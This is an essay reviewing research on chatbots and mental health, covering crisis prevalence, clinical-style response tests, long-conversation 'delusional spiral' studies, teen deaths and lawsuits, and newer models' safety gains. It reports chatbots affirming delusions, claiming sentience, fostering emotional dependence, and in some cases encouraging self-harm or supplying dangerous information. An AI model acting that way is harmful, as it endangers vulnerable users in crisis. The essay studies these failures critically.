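Almost no trial is large enough to detect very rare harms. If 1,000 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and argues for tracking how people change over time instead of measuring only their final state. A single questionnaire at the end of a trial would also miss someone who had a crisis in the second week and then recovered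 or dropped out.

### A million people a week

The best-known figures on warning signs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

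These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The share over a whole year could be much higher than in any one week, because different people have a crisis in different weeks.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. A detector might examine a million users, of whom 1,000 are in danger, and correctly flag 900 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would raise 999 false alarms, so more than half of the people it flagged would not be in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

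Even perfect detection wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who already have suicidal thoughts may turn to it for support. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many of these 1.2 million people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, which the company's figures can't establish. But with so many people in crisis using ChatGPT, how it responds to them matters a great deal, whatever caused the crisis.

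### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

In a 2025 study, Moore and colleagues wrote ten messages that a person with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder might send. They then checked replies from therapists and chatbots against clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with less than 80% for GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models and only about 50% for five publicly available therapy chatbots.

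The models nearly always handled mania well, and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. They did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. In one message, a person who had just lost a job asked for information that could be dangerous to someone who was suicidal. Some of the chatbots expressed sympathy and then supplied it. In another, a person was certain they were dead, and none of the models told the person they were alive.

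Ten messages are too few to give a precise failure rate. The standard was also strict, since a good therapist might first ask such a person to say more. But the human therapists had to meet the same standard and did much better.

A model's instructions can make it safer or less safe. In that study, guidance based on therapy manuals, including warnings not to enable suicidal thoughts or go along with delusions, greatly improved the models' replies. But in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), ordinary ChatGPT was often safer with simulated patients than models told to act as therapists. The researchers suggest that playing a therapist may have weakened the models' usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. If so, a company can't assume that calling its product a therapist makes it safer than ChatGPT.

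A chatbot can also detect a sign of danger and fail to follow it up. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared an LLM with clinicians in first interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. The LLM detected safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but described them properly less than half as often. In most runs, the patient revealed passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up, and the LLM changed the subject. A clinician would normally ask whether the patient had a plan, because the answer affects how urgently they need help.

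Chatbots seem to handle eating disorders especially badly. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 gave harmful responses about eating disorders 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 8% to 13% for suicide and self-harm. Companies may have worked harder to prevent harmful responses about suicide, or suicide risk may be easier to recognise. A request for a strict diet can look ordinary if the chatbot has no information about the person asking.

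### What happens in long conversations

Single-message tests can't show what happens when someone talks to a chatbot for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines longer use through 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. An LLM labelled the messages, and the researchers checked by hand every message it labelled as suicidal or violent.

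Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 confirmed messages. The chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It also sometimes encouraged users who had violent thoughts about other people, though the paper gives the rate as 17% in one place and 33% in another. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

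The chat histories also show how a delusion can grow. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one of the histories. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to send them.

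Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. But it is better evidence than the invented messages of what can go wrong, because real people's replies shaped what the chatbot wrote next.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, then used 18 of these histories to test other models. Each model received excerpts of up to 20 messages and wrote its own reply to each of the user's messages. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions, claimed to be sentient or showed similar behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. The original chatbots did so in 86.2% of theirs, but that figure is inflated because the researchers deliberately chose excerpts in which the original replies were harmful.

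Longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An LLM bases each reply on the preceding conversation, so a long history of agreeing with the user may make it more likely to agree again. This is probably only part of the explanation, because longer histories still had some effect after the researchers accounted for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies.

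Short safety tests therefore probably make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who use them most. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI listed safeguards in long conversations as something it needed to improve.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does.

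*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and the chatbot flatters them or makes things up. In a hypothetical case, a man who has barely slept for a week starts to see a pattern in car number plates. A friend would probably look worried and tell him to get some rest. A sycophantic chatbot might call the pattern fascinating and suggest what it could mean, leading him to stay up looking for more.

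Case reports fit this idea but show why it is hard to prove. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had set off the episode, so the chatbot was at most a contributor. But a chatbot could do serious harm if its replies lead a patient to distrust his doctors.

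In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) report on a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He had already been diagnosed with psychosis and started medication when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused his first delusions, but it may have helped sustain them. His growing use of it may equally have been a symptom, since he was also becoming more secretive. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

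The largest search for such cases, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, covered the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Researchers searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have got worse through chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

The figure of one in 1,400 may underestimate the share of psychiatric patients harmed by chatbots, because the search could find a case only if a patient mentioned the chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research group, thinks most cases went undetected. However, a clinician's note that a chatbot seemed to make a patient worse is a judgment, because nobody can know how that patient would have done without it. The number of cases rose over time, but Østergaard attributes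 part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

He nevertheless thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems right as practical advice, because doctors don't need proof that chatbots cause harm to warn a patient with delusions about a product that often agrees with its users. Proof would also be difficult to get, because assigning people with psychosis to a chatbot that might confirm their delusions would be unethical. Researchers could instead randomly assign some patients who already use a chatbot heavily to a version that ends long conversations or refuses to discuss the delusion.

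### Children and teenagers

Several deaths of minors have drawn attention to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, died by suicide in February 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, also died by suicide. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* notes that a family sued Character.AI over the death of a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with its chatbot. The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues reports that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including addiction, delusions and suicide.

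Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. In October 2026, Futurism reported that the company had announced its bankruptcy on the 12th of that month. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that it would not transfer the accounts of under-18s.

The lawsuits contain allegations, not findings about what caused a death, and the bankruptcy doesn't show whether the allegations are true. Court cases can reveal conversations that researchers would never otherwise see, but not how often such conversations happen or how many teenagers had similar ones without being harmed.

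Minors may be more vulnerable because they are still developing, but there is little research on them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms in both minors and adults, usually after they turned to a chatbot for intimacy or mental health support.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the better studies, which followed 3,843 adolescents. Those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more dependent on chatbots later, but dependence at the start did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that unhappiness leads teenagers to chatbots more than the reverse, which may also help explain why people who use companion chatbots heavily have lower well-being. But this result too is an average, and it could hide a small number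 of teenagers whom a chatbot harmed badly.

### Twenty-two kinds of harm, and few numbers

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers, 32 of which discussed risks in general without collecting data. They found 22 types of possible harm in those 32, including false information, bias, sycophancy, emotional dependence, manipulation and leaks of private data. Privacy came up most often, in 13 papers, but that shows only how often researchers worry about it. For most of the 22 harms, they found no good estimate of how many users are affected or how badly.

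The rest of the evidence has similar gaps. Of 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots replied to prepared prompts. These tests can show that a chatbot gives bad answers, but not whether users would act on them. Only seven papers dealt with AI psychosis, and six of those were purely theoretical. The one survey among the 29 studies suggested that harmful content rarely affects regular users' mental health.

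Some harms come from losing a chatbot. The review cites interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that had shut down. They compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Someone can therefore benefit from a companion and still be left worse off when the company shuts it down.

The review covers only papers about harm, so it can't show whether harms outweigh benefits. The researchers also didn't assess the quality of the studies they included.

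### People who say a chatbot kept them safe

A chatbot is always available and responds seriously to what people tell it. This puts some people at risk, but it probably leaves others better off. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, some students credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt. They can't know for certain what they would otherwise have done, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss their reports while accepting every report of harm.

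The two kinds of testimony come from samples skewed in opposite directions. The survey left out people who quit Replika early, and it could not include anyone who had died. Lawsuits and support groups mostly involve bereaved families and people who were harmed. Neither shows how the number of people helped compares with the number harmed.

Moore and colleagues (2025) cite a broader survey of American adults who used LLMs and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used an LLM for mental health support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. The Danish researchers also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have been constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or coping with loneliness.

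Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For many of the rest, the alternative to a chatbot is nobody at all, rather than one of the therapists who responded appropriately 93% of the time. A chatbot that responds to suicidal thoughts with sympathy and a crisis line number could help someone who is alone at night. But people with no one else to turn to may also have nobody to notice when the chatbot starts to agree with a delusion.

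## Would newer models change the results?

Newer models are probably safer for people in a crisis, but there is little sign so far that they make the average user feel better. In simulated conversations, the newest models go along with delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. Only one of the large trials, the expanded British advice trial, has compared an older model's effect on well-being with a newer one's. Discussing a problem with either GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro improved well-being no more than chatting about hobbies.

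### How old the tested systems are

The table lists some of the main trials. It gives the publication date where the data collection date is not available, so those data are older than the date shown.

| Trial | Model or system | Data collected |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes prevention app and human-led courses | Sweetch, which is not a chatbot | 2021 to 2024 |
| Fifteen minutes with a companion | Jessie, on GPT-3 and later GPT-4 | From April 2023 |
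| Managers with a human coach or a chatbot | Partly scripted chatbot with an unnamed LLM | From May 2024 |
| Diet chatbot with and without an LLM | Llama 3 8B | May and June 2024 |
| ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks | ChatGPT | Before March 2025 |
| Therabot and a waiting list | LLM with further training on therapy dialogues | Published 2025 |
| New students with a peer or a chatbot | GPT-4o mini | Published 2025 |
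| Warm and cold chatbots for a month | Llama-3.1-70B | Published 2025 |
| Exercise coach Beebo | GPT-4o | May and June 2025 |
| Personal advice, by Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | July 2025 |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Published 2026 |
| Personal advice, expanded version | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro | Published August 2026 |

The assistants in use in December 2026 are much newer than the version of GPT-4o in the advice trial. The models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came out two and a half years after it, in mid-November 2026.

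Some of this lag is unavoidable. The Sweetch trial followed each person for a year, so software that was new at the start would have been a year old by the end. Researchers may also need an older model for technical reasons. For example, Kirk and colleagues could make Llama warmer or colder only because Meta lets anyone download and alter it.

### GPT-5's advice was no better than GPT-4o's

A newer model doesn't always give advice that people prefer. *When AI Gives Advice* used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, it compared two popular Reddit comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had the same instructions. 161 people rated the comments and replies without knowing where they came from. The paper calls these raters experts, but they were online workers who said they had jobs such as teaching, counselling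 or personal training.

Both models got better ratings than the Reddit comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. For example, the raters found GPT-4o's replies slightly clearer, more supportive and more likely to work.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o gives better advice. When the raters ranked the replies, the two models did about equally well overall, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not significant. But GPT-5 did better on general tests of ability, so it should have been clearly ahead if advice improved in step with mathematics and reasoning.

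The ratings may also depend heavily on presentation. In a second study, the researchers had an LLM revise the top Reddit comments, which increased their average length from 113 words to 317. A new group of 49 raters ranked these revised comments best overall, ahead of GPT-4o's replies, which had also been revised. When the raters considered long-term benefit, they ranked GPT-4o's revised replies first. Nobody in either study followed the advice, so we can't tell from the ratings which source would have helped more.

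OpenAI's latest models may have a similar problem. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the 6.2 models very smart but said there was more work to do on making them nice to work with (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### Newer models handle crises better

The evidence of progress is much stronger for safety. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians and reported large improvements. In the table, the first column of figures compares the update with GPT-4o, and the other two compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

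| Subject of the conversation | Undesired replies, as judged by clinicians | Replies in real use that fell short of OpenAI's policy | Score on OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 92%, up from 27% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 91%, up from 77% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer | 97%, up from 50% |

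The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model with different weaknesses would score higher on such tests even if it were no better overall. The clinicians' judgments are better evidence, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

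The update came about two months after the version it replaced, and both were called GPT-5. So the improvement probably came from training on these particular conversations, and a company that doesn't do this training can't count on getting the same result from a more capable model.

Transluce, an independent evaluator, has since made the broadest comparison of model generations. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

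The remaining failures often involved requests for help with a practical task. A recent model might help with a short story even when details suggest it is about the user's own suicide, or occasionally help someone write farewell notes. Transluce could test the older models only through the versions offered to software developers, which may have behaved differently from those in the apps most people used. Even so, the gap between older and newer models is large, and it fits the earlier finding by Moore and colleagues that GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o with real users' delusional conversations.

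Progress is uneven, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people for help.

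Even a large improvement in safety might not show up in a trial that measures well-being. People in crisis are a small share of users, and trials such as Therabot's screened many of them out. A new model could therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes without changing the average depression score.

### Emotional bonds depend more on the company than on the model's age

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models encourage one-sided emotional bonds. An LLM played four invented users, including a widowed retiree and a computer science student. Each began with an ordinary request. In most conversations, the user then spent up to 12 messages treating the chatbot more and more as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. In a control condition, the user did none of this.

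Two LLM judges then scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). One of the judges was the same model that had played the users. The table shows the first judge's average score across all conditions for eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Several companies have since released newer models.

| Company | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
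| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| xAI | An older fast version of Grok | 0.99 |

For both Google and xAI, the newer model scored close to the older one. Scores differed much more between companies. Singh and colleagues conclude that a company's training choices matter more than the size of the model, which seems right, although eight models are a small sample.

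All eight averages are below 1, the neutral score, partly because they include the control conversations. But when users escalated in all three ways at once, Grok and Gemini 3 Flash had passed 1.5 by the twelfth message, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash drifted about twice as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer model did worse on this measure. This would fit the trend towards more relationship-seeking models that Kirk and colleagues found.

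The exact scores are unreliable because the two judges used the scale differently. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and 2.4 times according to the second. The first judge was a Claude model, but the second, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking. The lack of human participants is a more serious gap. The trials of warm and flattering chatbots found small effects on attachment and satisfaction with other people, but nobody has tested whether users of a low-scoring model end up less dependent or less lonely.

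### Limits that better models could remove

Factual errors are the most obvious limitation that newer models could remove. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-6 models make substantially fewer factual errors than their predecessors in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, scores adjusted for answer length rose from 51.8 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

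But GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original HealthBench. Its answers were about 45% shorter and left out details that earn points on the test. A shorter answer may be easier to use, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean patients would be worse off.

For users under 18, conversations about eating disorders were among the areas where Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might therefore respond better to requests like the ones that produced very low-calorie meal plans for teenagers, but nobody has repeated that study with the new model.

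Researchers have tested whether newer models make fewer errors, but not whether people are healthier as a result. The experiment by Bean and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would be, because people who used its models made no better decisions than people without them, even though the models were good at naming illnesses on their own. To improve those decisions, a newer model would have to ask the right questions and make the important suggestion hard to miss.

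Memory is easier to improve, and trials have tested it more directly, with little sign of a benefit. But they tested fairly crude forms of memory. None tested a chatbot that could notice, over three months, that a user's mood drops whenever she skips lunch with colleagues.

Weak adaptation may be the most important of these limits for therapy and coaching. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Emotional support was a common strength, but the models did worst at helping users learn and build skills. In those evaluations, they showed the desired behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. This resembles the CBT study in which a chatbot did well on empathy and worse on guiding people to their own conclusions.

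Developers can improve this skill, as Limbic's researchers did by adding clinical-reasoning software to ordinary models. No randomised trial has yet compared depression or goal progress between users of a chatbot that adapts well and users of one that adapts badly. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built with more than 80 mental health experts, covering everyday conversations as well as emergencies. This test also scores the chatbot's replies and doesn't measure what happens to the user.

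### Limits that may remain

In the trial with first-year students, a warmer or more eloquent model would probably not have closed the gap with human partners, because the chatbot Sam was already more empathetic than they were. People also get things from each other that don't depend on the quality of the conversation, such as sharing their lives and meeting each other's friends, and Sam couldn't offer these.

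That explanation is plausible but untested. The trial used one small model, so it can't show whether a better one would have reduced loneliness more. Future chatbots may also be able to connect users with other people. For example, a company could build one that asks two lonely users in the same town whether they would like to meet. If that helped, much of the benefit would come from the new friend rather than the chatbot.

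How much a newer model can help also depends on whether users follow through. A better exercise plan helps only if the user exercises, and better replies could not have helped the managers who never opened their coaching chatbot. The trials of Beebo and Limbic Care suggest that getting people to spend more time with a chatbot is not enough. But neither trial compared a weaker model with a stronger one, so a stronger model might still get more users to follow through.

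Newer systems might help users find a human therapist. OpenAI now offers always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent like this might find a therapist who takes the user's insurance and book the appointment, which would remove a step where many people give up. None of the trials tested a system that could do this.

Researchers could settle these questions most directly by randomly assigning people to an old model, a new one or no chatbot during the same period, with the same instructions, and following them for several months. If the old model improved depression by 0.3 standard deviations and the new one by 0.4, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The expanded British advice trial had 6,474 people in total, but each had only one 20-minute conversation.
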